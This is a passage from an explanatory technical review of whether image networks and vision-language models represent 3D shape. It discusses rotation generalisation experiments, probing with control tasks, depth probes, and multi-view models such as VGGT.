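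A simpler comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. A network was trained on views at −15 and 15 degrees, then tested at 0 and 30 degrees, which are both 15 degrees from the nearest trained view. Nearest-view lookup therefore predicts equal accuracy, but the network did better at 0. Summing over both trained views predicts this difference, because with the 40-degree bell curve from the earlier example, the total is 1.86 at 0 degrees and 1.46 at 30 degrees.

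The best test would be to fit Poggio and Edelman's network to the same training views, choose its width to match the single-view results, and compare its errors with ResNet-18's at every angle. Until someone does this, summing memorized views seems to describe these networks better than building 3D models, since it explains both their failures beyond the trained range and their successes between trained views.

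### Flipped pictures as extra views

Siddiqui and colleagues also trained networks on views at −60, 0 and 60 degrees. When trained on more clips, the networks improved sharply at angles from 100 to 260 degrees, where the researchers saw no supporting training examples. The researchers took this as a hint that the network shares knowledge between clips.

However, the training did include something close to those views. From directly behind, a clip looks roughly like its front view flipped left to right. The researchers flipped training pictures at random, so the network also saw near-copies of the views at 120, 180 and 240 degrees. These and the original three views are evenly spaced around the circle. The match is close for a thin wire but not exact, because perspective, shading and the order in which wires overlap differ.

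Flips may also help explain why networks began to do well with three evenly spaced views, since flipping turns three such views into six. They can't explain the results for 4, 6 or 12 views, because those sets already contain the opposite of each view. Training without flips would show how much they matter.

The flips were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the improvement with more clips. But more clips also meant more pictures. At three views per clip, 10 clips give 30 pictures and 10,000 clips give 30,000. The improvement could come from practice with other shapes or from more data.

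The result was clearer when the researchers added random rotations within the image plane to the training pictures. Accuracy improved for clips that rolled within that plane but not for clips that tipped forwards. A system with a 3D model would not have needed the extra pictures. The network handled the kinds of rotation in its training pictures but didn't generalise to a new kind.

### What a network learns from other objects

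People usually meet a new object after seeing many similar ones from all sides. Siddiqui and colleagues' networks had no such experience, because they saw every clip from the same few angles. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) gave networks this experience while training them to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as aeroplanes. The networks saw between 10 and 40 of the objects in every orientation, and the rest only in a limited set of orientations. In one version, the limited set covered a full turn about one axis but only about 6 and 14 degrees to either side on the other two. The researchers then tested whether the networks could name the partly seen objects in the missing orientations.

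The networks recognised objects in three kinds of new orientation: small turns from a trained one, rotations of a trained view within the image plane, and poses with a silhouette like a trained one, such as an aeroplane seen from behind after training from the front. Everywhere else, accuracy was at or below the chance level of 2%. Training on more aeroplanes shown from all sides, with the total number of pictures held at 200,000, improved accuracy mostly for rotations within the image plane.

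The researchers turned these rules into a formula that scores each orientation by how close it is to the trained ones, how much it resembles an in-plane rotation of one of them, and how similar its silhouette is to theirs. The scores correlated with the networks' accuracy at above 0.8 in every experiment. This is a good fit, but the formula has several adjustable constants, and correlation doesn't measure whether the scores match the overall level of accuracy.

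The difference between in-plane rotation and rotation in depth is what one would expect if the network learns general rules about images. The same rule describes in-plane rotation for every picture, so a network can learn it from some aeroplanes and apply it to others. For a rotation in depth, the network would first have to work out the new aeroplane's shape, and the networks didn't learn to do this from seeing forty aeroplanes from every side.

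Cooper and colleagues speculate that the networks failed on these rotations because parts of an aeroplane hide one another. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks also fail on paperclips, which hide almost nothing. The worst scores may also be misleading. In the orientations missing for the partly seen aeroplanes, every training picture showed a fully seen one, so a network could learn that any aeroplane in such a pose must be one of those. This would push accuracy on the partly seen aeroplanes below chance even if the network had some information about their shape.

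Units in the second-to-last layer behaved as we would expect if networks generalise through shared features. Units that responded to a fully seen aeroplane in many orientations tended to respond to a partly seen one in those orientations too, and networks with more of this invariance were more accurate. A unit that detects a tail fin in any in-plane rotation will work for any aeroplane with a similar fin, without the network needing a 3D model of the aeroplane.

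### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network that has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first car from the side. They trained networks to name both the object and the viewpoint, and left some combinations of the two out of training. One dataset had 15,000 realistic renderings of five car models, seen from five ranges of direction that together covered a quarter turn. Another had photographs of toy vehicles from six directions.

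With the number of training pictures held constant, networks that saw more combinations of object and viewpoint did better on the missing combinations and slightly worse on those they had seen. The researchers checked that the improvement didn't come from training viewpoints being closer to the missing ones. This result is more encouraging than Cooper and colleagues', but the task was easier. The networks had only five or six objects to choose from, and each range of directions in the car dataset was 18 degrees wide, so a missing view was never far from trained views of other cars, and often not far from trained views of the same car.

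Madan and colleagues also compared a single network that learned both tasks with a separate network for each task. The separate networks did much better on the missing combinations. This is modest evidence against anything like alignment, because a system that first works out the pose and then uses it to check the shape should benefit from learning the two together. The successful networks had some units that responded to one car from all directions and others that responded to one direction for all cars.

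### Why ordinary networks behave like summed views

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theoretical reason for these failures. If a network's layers are extremely wide, training it is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method, kernel regression. The trained network's output for a new image $\mathbf{x}$ is then

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i c_i\,k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i),$$

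where the $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the training images, $k$ is a measure of similarity that depends only on the network's design, and training sets the weights $c_i$. This has the same form as Poggio and Edelman's sum over stored views. The main differences are that the sum includes the training images of every class and that the similarity is not a simple bell curve.

In the setting Perin and Deny studied, a network can recognise an object in a pose left out of training only if the neighbouring poses look enough like it, compared with how much the object looks like other objects. Seeing the other objects in every pose doesn't help on its own. Perin and Deny trained networks on handwritten digits at eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, and left out the upright pose of one digit. Three kinds of network classified the other poses well but did much worse on the missing one, even after more than 1,000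 passes through the data. The networks succeeded when the orientations were more closely spaced.

The theory is an approximation, because the measure of similarity changes during training in real networks. Cooper and colleagues' networks did transfer some of what they learned about in-plane rotation from one aeroplane to another, which would be difficult for a sum based on fixed similarities. Even so, the theory gives a reason to expect any ordinary network to interpolate well and extrapolate poorly, whatever the objects.

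Khazoum and colleagues found the same weakness in standard networks trained to judge whether two pictures showed the same block figure or a figure and its mirror image. The networks were nearly perfect on figures from their training set. On new figures, they handled rotations within the image plane but performed at chance on rotations in depth.

Their own model, by contrast, reached 96% on new figures turned in depth. Its first stage turns each picture into a 3D grid of numbers. During training, the model had to rotate the grid for one view to reproduce another view of the same figure, without being given the correct depths. When the researchers removed the first stage, the next stage could no longer describe the figures and the model couldn't do the task.

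So a network can learn to handle unfamiliar shapes rotated in depth if its designers build in the rule for rotating. The result is weaker evidence about rotation around unfamiliar axes. The first stage can in principle rotate its numbers about any axis, but in the test the figures turned only about the vertical axis and the camera stayed at one height.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

The networks in these experiments each learned a narrow set of objects, such as paperclips, aeroplanes or five models of car. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed that networks trained on large collections of photographs also misidentified familiar objects in unfamiliar poses. Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny later tested 37 networks and found that they did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual pose. Networks trained on rotated pictures coped with rotations in the image plane, but still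 struggled with rotations in depth.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people as well as networks. They rendered 3D models of 51 everyday things, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a fire engine, each in 180 random rotations on a blank background. They ran EfficientNet, a strong image network, on the pictures. For each object they chose an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet got right and, for 45 of the objects, a rotated view that it got wrong, which gave 147 pictures. The task was to choose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly.

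Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering checkerboard followed each picture to interrupt processing. Everyone then saw the same pictures without a time limit. The researchers gave the same test to five vision networks and seven vision-language models.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
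| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The best vision network, SWAG, was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and scored 70.1% on the rotated objects. Guessing would score 50%, so if SWAG guessed whenever it didn't recognise an object, it recognised only about 40% of the objects.

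Nearly half of the rotated pictures were chosen because EfficientNet got them wrong, which biased the test against networks. The five vision networks averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right. But people still did better on the second group, where they were almost perfect and the best vision network scored 82%. The failures were also not especially rare cases, since EfficientNet fails on about one random pose in seven.

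Networks scored slightly higher than people on objects in upright poses, which photographers prefer. People's few errors on these seem to have been slips of the finger or misunderstood labels. The networks also did well when the objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the computer-generated look of the pictures can't explain the drop in their scores at larger rotations.

### Do people in a hurry fail like networks?

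People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the vision networks. This could mean that both use the same quick process and that people need extra time for something more. To test this, the researchers checked whether people and networks made mistakes on the same pictures.

The measure they used, error consistency, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, will both be right on 49% of pictures and both be wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. The formula is

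$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If these two viewers agreed on 79% of pictures, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. The vision networks' errors were much more consistent with each other than with those of hurried people. The choice of pictures probably contributed, because networks tend to share EfficientNet's mistakes. A similar score doesn't show that people and networks fail for the same reason.

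Ollikka and colleagues think that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. Most people couldn't tell a jellyfish from a lampshade in 40 milliseconds, but the networks could, perhaps from the pattern on its surface. The explanation is based on a handful of pictures, and Ollikka and colleagues say that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

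Lilova and colleagues found something similar when they matched image patches across views. A durian and a head of broccoli, which have distinctive surfaces on every side, were among the easiest objects for every network, and a rack was the hardest.

People's accuracy rose by almost 19 percentage points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds. At Shepard and Metzler's rate of 60 degrees per second, the extra time would allow less than 7 degrees of rotation, so slow mental rotation is an unlikely explanation unless people continue rotating the object from memory after the picture disappears. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may be gathering more evidence from the image, or that signals may be passing back and forth within the visual system. The vision networks can't use extra time in this way.

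### Have newer models simply seen more angles?

Gemini's scores are the obvious exception, and Ollikka and colleagues offer three possible explanations. A vision-language model receives both names with the picture, so it might check which one fits better, as a person can. Gemini's training data might have included more pictures or more rotated objects. It might also have included these particular 3D models, which were available online. Google has published too little about Gemini's training for anyone to choose between these explanations.

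A large number of photographs does not guarantee coverage of every pose. SWAG was trained on billions of Instagram photos and still did badly, presumably because people rarely photograph a fire engine from below. Rendered 3D models, video and product pictures from all sides would fill the gaps better. A model trained on these could do well on everyday objects in any pose without being able to work out how an object looks from an unseen angle.

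The models in the 2024 test are now several generations old. Results from rerunning it on current models would be hard to interpret, because the pictures have been public since then and may be in the training data. Tests on other material give some indication that newer models still have trouble with transformations.

- *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that every model matched shapes well above chance, but that accuracy fell below 80% when several changes were combined. People scored nearly 100%.
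- *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether nine models could predict what a picture would look like upside down. All of them did badly, and they were also unreliable at picking the rotated version from four candidates. An upside-down picture needs no depth information, so this is a much easier transformation than a turn in depth.
- In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), models could tell whether an object had turned but not by how much. When they had to give an exact angle, at least 91.8% of the answers from every model were 0, 90 or 180 degrees.

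These results are hard to reconcile with a system that recognises objects by solving for their pose, because such a system would have the angle available. But a model might use an angle internally without being able to report it in words.

Recognition also seems to vary with viewpoint. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, could tell if an engineering drawing and a 3D rendering showed the same part. Every model but Gemini recognised true matches least often when the rendering showed the part from above or below, angles that photographers tend to avoid. Part of the drop came from the models answering "no" more readily on these views, since they were often better at rejecting false matches there. Claude correctly rejected 72% of false matches on top views but 48 to 49% on side views.

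A cleaner test would use objects that nobody has photographed. Researchers could generate new paperclips, show a current model two views of one clip taken 60 degrees apart, then rotate the clip about a new axis and ask the model to pick it out from similar ones. A model that worked out the clip's shape from the two views should succeed, and training on many views of everyday objects wouldn't help.

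## Is 3D structure present inside networks trained on single images?

Recognition tests show where a network fails but reveal little about what it computes to reach its answer. A network could work out the depth of every visible surface in a photograph and still fail to recognise the object from behind. Researchers therefore also examine networks' internal features, mostly in models trained on single images, such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

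### What a probe can and cannot show

To test whether a network represents depth, researchers train a probe to predict depth from the network's frozen features, using photographs with known depths, then score it on photographs left out of its training. Most current vision networks are transformers, which cut a picture into small patches and compute a list of numbers, often 768, for each patch at every layer. The probe predicts each patch's depth from that patch's list alone.

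A linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results plus a constant, so it has only 769 adjustable values. If it succeeds, the network has already done nearly all the computation needed to estimate depth. A probe with multiple layers can find information that the features hold in a more complex form, but it can also learn to estimate depth by itself. In the extreme case, a large probe attached to raw pixels is a new depth-estimating network.

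Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in language. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's features. For comparison they made up a control task, in which each word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it everywhere, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, and a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined

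$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have learned almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

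*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, still presents selectivity as a standard check, but it can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its real score, although other tests suggested that the method learned very little. The check relies on the features holding nothing relevant to the control task's random labels, but features that identify each word give a probe most of what it needs to look up that word's label.

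Control tasks also need items that recur, as words do, and photographs rarely repeat. Vision researchers often run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights instead. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with a transformer trained only to name objects. On photographs of rooms, a linear probe's average depth error was 0.875 metres at the best layers, compared with about 1.1 metres for the untrained copy, so training reduced the error by only about a fifth. The untrained copy did better than a constant guess, probably because its features record where each patch sits in the picture, and the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually close to the camera. A probe with 197,000 weights did slightly worse than the linear one, so the depth information in the trained network seems to have been in a simple form.

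Both checks concern whether the information is there. A network that names chairs could carry depth through its middle layers and never use it.

### Surfaces and matches in frozen features

El Banani and colleagues tested 26 versions of publicly available networks. To predict depth and surface normals (the direction each bit of surface faces), they used a probe that takes in features from three stages of the network. The probe had several layers because they saw no reason why a network should store 3D properties linearly. One set of pictures showed rooms and another showed objects such as toys. The depth score is the percentage of pixels predicted to within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so a point 2 metres away counts as correct if the probe puts it between 1.6 and 2.5 metres.

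The matching test compares features directly, without a probe. For each point on an object in one picture, a program finds the point with the most similar features in a second picture. It keeps the 1,000 most distinctive matches, those whose best candidate is much more similar than the second best. It then uses a 3D scan of the object to check whether the two points in each match lie close together on the real surface.

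The table gives both kinds of score as percentages. The matching columns show the angle between the two views. Each network's scores come from its layer with the highest average.

| Network and what it learned to do | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Matches, 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, match crops of one picture | 93.4 | 68.8 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
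| DeiT III, name objects | 86.9 | 59.7 | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, generate pictures from text | 82.6 | 51.9 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MiDaS, predict depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 82.2 | 56.3 | 33.1 | 22.9 |
| MAE, fill in missing patches | 67.9 | 36.3 | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, match pictures to captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

A probe trained on DINOv2's features produced depth maps detailed enough to show a cow's ear. With CLIP's features, the maps were blurry and seemed to follow rough rules, such as that floors are close. The same gap appeared in surface normals. In indoor scenes, the probe came within 11.25 degrees of the true direction for 62.0% of pixels with DINOv2 and 28.9% with CLIP. Both models were tested with the same kind of probe, so the probe alone can't explain the gap. But El Banani and colleagues report no results for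 an untrained network, so it is unclear how far CLIP's scores are above what a probe could get from patch positions alone.

Learning from captions may not explain CLIP's weakness. A convolutional version of CLIP, in which each layer combines neighbouring patches, scored 78.1% on depth in rooms, against 52.5% for a transformer trained on the same captioned pictures. DINOv2 also had an advantage, because its developers chose its training photographs partly for their resemblance to existing datasets, including the room pictures used in this test.

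Any network will lose some matches at large angles because the two views share less surface, but this can't explain the differences between networks. Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 did equally well on small turns, but after turns of 90 to 120 degrees DINOv2 found almost three times as many correct matches.

El Banani and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's features to match parts between pictures of two different chairs. When the chairs faced different ways, the features matched legs to legs and seat corners to seat corners, but often the wrong ones. The matches seemed to depend only on the kind of part and its position in the picture, such as "chair leg, on the right". On aeroplanes, the features still matched the nose and the upright tail fin after large turns, but mixed up the left and right stabilisers. A system that stores labelled parts with their picture positions would make these errors,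 whereas one with a 3D model would distinguish one leg from another.

Good matching isn't proof of a 3D model either. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) reports that DINOv2 matched points across views very well but did poorly when probes had to recover global 3D properties from its features. A network can match points by colour and texture, which would explain why a durian and broccoli were so easy in Lilova and colleagues' test of patch labels. CLIP ranked third in that test, behind the DINO family and well ahead of the newer SigLIP2 and C-RADIOv2, although it did so badly on surfaces. Knowing what a thing is helps a network assign labels such as "sofa", and CLIP learns this from captions.

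Newer networks have improved most at representing the visible surface. According to *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), simply transferring DINOv3 to relative depth estimation beats the Depth Anything series, which was built for that task. Consistency between views remains a problem. In *Multi-View Foundation Models*, Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025) note that networks such as DINOv2 process each image separately and do not always give the same 3D point consistent features. To improve consistency, they had to add layers that exchange information between views.

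### Which way an object faces

A depth map doesn't specify which way a car is facing. To test whether networks encode this kind of information, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet3D*, had 30 people mark the pose of more than 86,000 photographed objects from 200 categories. They aligned the categories so that, for example, all vehicles with wheels share the same "front". They trained three linear classifiers on each network's features to predict the camera's direction around the object, its angle of elevation and its roll. Each classifier chose among 40 bins of 9 degrees.

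DINOv2's features gave a pose within 30 degrees of the truth for 56.3% of objects, followed by MAE (46.6%), MiDaS (40.5%), CLIP (39.7%) and DeiT III (36.6%). Within 10 degrees, the figures were 26.1% for DINOv2 and 16.8% for CLIP. A fixed guess would come within 30 degrees less than 1% of the time if poses were spread evenly over all rotations. Part of the gap between that and the models' scores may arise because photographers favour certain angles, which a probe can learn. Some poses also follow from the category by convention. A bottle looks the same from every side, so Ma and colleagues gave all bottles the same direction, and a probe can get that direction right just by recognising a bottle.

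Accuracy varied widely by type of object. With DINOv2, the probe was right for about 75% of furniture and vehicles but only 23.5% of sports equipment. The gaps between networks were much smaller than in El Banani and colleagues' tests. MiDaS, which had learned depth directly, was hardly better than CLIP, so a network can represent surfaces well without representing pose well.

Ma and colleagues also trained whole networks to estimate pose on 63 of the categories and tested them on the other 137. The best network's estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose 37.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the same design trained on those 137 categories. A network that fits a simple 3D shape to the image, a form of analysis by synthesis, did worst on the new categories (29.5%). It did best on familiar categories (57.4%), where it had to get both the category and the pose right. Built-in 3D geometry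 seems to have helped with familiar categories but not with new ones.

### Same shape or mirror image, layer by layer

A network can work out the pose of a familiar object, such as a car, from knowing what it looks like from each side. Mason and colleagues' mental rotation test is more demanding because it includes new block figures, for which that knowledge doesn't help. The test has seven sets of 20,000 picture pairs, and the two pictures in a pair show either the same thing or mirror images. Two sets show block figures, three show rotated text and two show fruit on a table.

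Mason and colleagues tested four kinds of network (a transformer trained to name objects, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3), each in three sizes. At every layer, they averaged the features over all patches into one list of 768 to 1,280 numbers per picture. For each pair of pictures, a small network reduced both lists to 128 numbers. A classifier then received only the size of the difference between the shortened lists and labelled the pair "same" or "mirrored". In effect, this probe had to find numbers that stay similar when a shape is rotated but change when it is reflected.

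When the camera moved around a block figure at a constant height, every network did better than chance at some layer. When the camera could move anywhere, only the largest DINOv3 beat chance, at about layers 18 and 19. Most networks' performance levelled off in the middle layers and fell towards the end. This would be expected if the last layers discard pose and handedness, which ordinary training encourages. The network trained to name objects did worse than those that learned without category labels.

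These experiments had no control task and no untrained network for comparison. The figures had only five to nine cubes, and the description of the data doesn't mention keeping any shape out of training entirely, so a classifier with a hidden layer could have memorised some shapes. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would swap the labels "same" and "mirrored" for a random half of the shapes. No general rule about handedness fits these labels, so if the same classifier still scored well, it would be memorising shapes.

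Comparing layers by accuracy alone is also risky. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of their language model scored slightly higher than the second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that individual words are easier to identify there. The gap between DINOv3's layer 18 and all its other layers on unrestricted turns is more striking, but nobody can be sure how much of it reflects geometry until someone runs the controls.

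MAE came second in Ma and colleagues' pose test but failed the block-figure task at every layer. Features can apparently encode which way a familiar car faces without containing enough information to tell an unfamiliar shape from its reflection.

### What the circle in the features shows

Mason and colleagues also rotated one block figure through a full circle and plotted its features along two principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. In layer 3 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed no clear pattern. In layer 16, they formed a smooth ring, in order of rotation angle. The researchers took this as a sign of emerging equivariance.

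The ring is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that only stores views also produces one. An example is a set of twelve bell-curve units from the stored-views network, with preferred views every 30 degrees and a width of 40 degrees. Each unit's response rises and falls as the object turns. The two largest principal components capture about 80% of the variation in these responses. Plotted on those components, the responses trace an almost perfect circle, even though nothing in the system represents depth. The ring appears whenever nearby views get similar codes, the similarity depends mainly on the angle between them, and the object returns to where it started.

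The ring shows that layer 16 records the angle smoothly for this figure, since features that didn't vary with viewpoint would give a single point, and features that jumped between unrelated codes would give a scatter. But a ring for a single object can't show equivariance, which requires one map that turns the code of any object into its code after a given rotation. Researchers could test for this by fitting the map for a 30-degree turn on some figures and applying it to figures left out of the fit. Two shapes can look alike from the front and different after a turn, so a map that works on new shapes would mean that the features contain information about depth.

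### Units that respond alike to left and right profiles

Some units appear to respond alike to views half a turn apart for reasons unrelated to 3D shape. In one face-processing area of the monkey brain, neurons respond alike to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, found the same pattern in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They showed it 225 objects from nine angles between −90 and 90 degrees and recorded how much each layer's response differed between every pair of views. They then correlated this table of differences with its own left-right reflection. A high correlation means that the layer distinguishes views but treats mirrored ones alike.

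For faces, chairs and aeroplanes, the value stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped to more than 0.6 in the next layer, which pools information from the whole picture. It stayed low in every layer for flowers and fruit, which have no clear plane of symmetry. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

The training labels mattered more than the pictures. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and their mirrored copies. When a 7 and a reversed 7 had the same label, the network developed mirror-symmetric responses to faces, though it had never seen a face. When the same pictures had separate labels for reversed digits, it mostly didn't. The responses depended on local features, since a unit's preference for mirrored views largely survived when the researchers cut out the image patches that drove the unit and shuffled their positions.

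A unit of this kind would pass a test of viewpoint invariance that compared left and right profiles, even though it has only learned to ignore left-right flips. It is also unsuited to mental rotation tasks, which require telling an object from its mirror image.

### Changing depth inside a network

To learn whether a network uses depth, researchers have to change the depth in its features and see what happens to its output. Sanghavi tried a version of this on the object-naming transformer. If $\mathbf{h}$ is a patch's features and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the direction along which the linear probe reads depth, the altered features are

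$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}.$$

Removing $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ from the features raised the probe's error by 49 to 165%, depending on the layer, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. But the altered features have no component along $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, so the probe must predict the same depth for every patch, whether or not the network uses depth. Sanghavi acknowledges that the result shows only that the direction matters to the probe, and that a causal claim would require measuring the network's classifications.

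Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, ran a better test on an early version of Stable Diffusion trained without depth information. The model started from random noise and removed some of it at each of 15 steps to produce a picture. Linear probes on its features predicted the finished picture's depth map with an error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for a copy with random weights. In one example, the probes showed the layout of a hotel room by the fifth step, while the depth estimator MiDaS, applied to the unfinished picture, could not detect it until step 11.

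The researchers then shifted a picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels both vertically and horizontally, and adjusted the model's features during the first three steps until the probe read out the shifted map. They kept the text prompt and starting noise the same and let the model finish. Over 1,855 trials, the median error between the new picture's depth map and the shifted one was 0.63, compared with the 1.02 expected if the change had no effect. So the features that the probe reads help determine the picture.

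It is less certain that those features represent depth as such. Shifting a depth map also moves the object across the picture, and a code that only marks where the object and background are could produce the same result. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes interventions that push an object into a chosen quarter of the picture without using depth. In a more specific experiment, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and moved it further away. The object appeared in the picture and looked more distant as its depth increased. But they tried this on only a few pictures, and they had already shrunk the distant object in the map by hand to respect perspective, so its smaller size in the picture isn't independent evidence.

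Even if Stable Diffusion uses depth, it uses the depth of only one view. Engineers who use such models to build 3D objects sometimes get animals with several faces, because each view looks plausible on its own but nothing makes the views consistent with each other. El Banani and colleagues suspect that this has the same cause as the confusion between chair legs.

Researchers could run the equivalent test on recognition without a generator. They could remove depth from DINOv2's features, train a fresh probe to confirm that it is gone, and then measure whether the network still matches an object's points after a 60-degree turn. If it did, the matches would have to come from something other than shape.

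## Does training on several views of a scene change the answer?

DINOv2's trouble with matching points after large turns may come from its training, which never required it to relate two views of the same object. Multi-view models learn from several photographs of each scene, so they have to relate views.

### What the models learn to produce

*DUSt3R* (2023) introduced the approach. The network takes two photographs, with no information about the cameras, and outputs a point map for each, giving every pixel a 3D position. Both maps use the first camera's coordinates, so for the second photograph the network has to estimate both the shape of the surface and where the second camera stood relative to the first.

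During training, as *D²USt3R* (2025) summarises it, the network pays a penalty for the distance between its predicted points and the true ones. It also outputs a confidence for each pixel. If the error at a pixel is $e$ and the confidence is $c$, the main part of the penalty is

$$c\,e - \alpha \log c,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. High confidence makes errors expensive, and the second term stops the network from setting every confidence to zero. The penalty is smallest when $c = \alpha/e$, so the best policy is to output a confidence inversely proportional to the error that the network should expect. A pixel with an expected error of 2 cm should get five times the confidence of one with an expected error of 10 cm.

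*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to anywhere from one to hundreds of images. Its network, with about 1.2 billion parameters, predicts each image's camera, depth map and point map, and tracks chosen points from image to image. It is a fairly standard transformer that starts from DINOv2's features, with no projection formula or other rule of geometry programmed into it. In a transformer's attention layers, each patch collects information from other patches in proportion to the weights it assigns them. VGGT alternates between layers in which patches attend only to their own image and layers in which they attend to all the images.

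VGGT learns geometry from its training data. Each training step uses 2 to 24 pictures of one scene, along with correct depths and camera positions from sensors, graphics programs or older reconstruction software. The 17 datasets cover rooms, streets and landmarks, and several show everyday objects filmed from many sides.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler design in *Depth Anything 3*. They took an ordinary DINOv2 transformer and let patches from different images attend to each other in some of its later layers. For each pixel, the network predicts a depth $D$ and a ray, made up of the camera's position $\mathbf{t}$ and the pixel's viewing direction $\mathbf{d}$, so the 3D point is $\mathbf{t} + D\,\mathbf{d}$. Real depth measurements are often noisy or incomplete, so the researchers trained a second network only on synthetic images and aligned its detailed depths with the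 measurements. Depth Anything 3 estimated camera positions 35.7% more accurately than VGGT on average. VGGT's 2026 successor, VGGT-Ω, also predicts only depths and cameras, according to *Latent Bridge* (2026).

These outputs describe only surfaces that appear in at least one picture. They are 2.5D sketches in a shared coordinate frame, so they have the link between views that may be missing under the intermediate account. They give a complete 3D model of a bent paperclip, but not of a chair photographed only from the front.

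VGGT's outputs also don't seem to come from a single internal model of the scene. The network predicts each point's position directly, but one can also calculate it from the predicted depth and camera. If both came from one model, they should agree. On a set of building and room scans, the direct predictions had an average error of 0.709 and the calculated ones 0.677.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether VGGT could learn to draw an object from a new direction. After further training, it received four pictures of a household object and a new camera position, and produced the new picture directly. Its mean squared pixel error was about 35% larger than that of LVSM, a specialised network that also received the camera positions for the four pictures. VGGT's features are a good starting point for drawing new views. But four pictures can cover most of a small object, so the test provides little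 evidence of how well VGGT can draw sides that none of them show.

### The odd-one-out test

Bonnen and colleagues tested whether this training leads to human-level shape perception, using a benchmark called MOCHI. Each trial has three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the viewer has to pick out the different object. The objects include chairs, cars, lamps, abstract shapes and "greebles", which are invented figures with protruding parts. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total. Nobody saw an object in more than one trial, and there was no feedback after a short practice.

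VGGT received no training on this task. The researchers used the confidence values that it already produces, in four steps.

1. They gave VGGT the pictures two at a time, which makes three pairs.
2. For each pair, VGGT predicted depths and a confidence for every pixel.
3. They averaged the confidences to get one number per pair.
4. They chose the picture whose two pairs had the lowest confidence.

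Suppose A and A′ are pictures of the same object and B is a picture of a different one. The confidence score is 1.8 for A with A′, 1.2 for A with B, and 1.3 for A′ with B. The averages are then 1.5 for A, 1.55 for A′ and 1.25 for B, so B has the lowest average and is the odd one out. With three pictures, this method always chooses the picture that is not in the pair with the highest confidence score.

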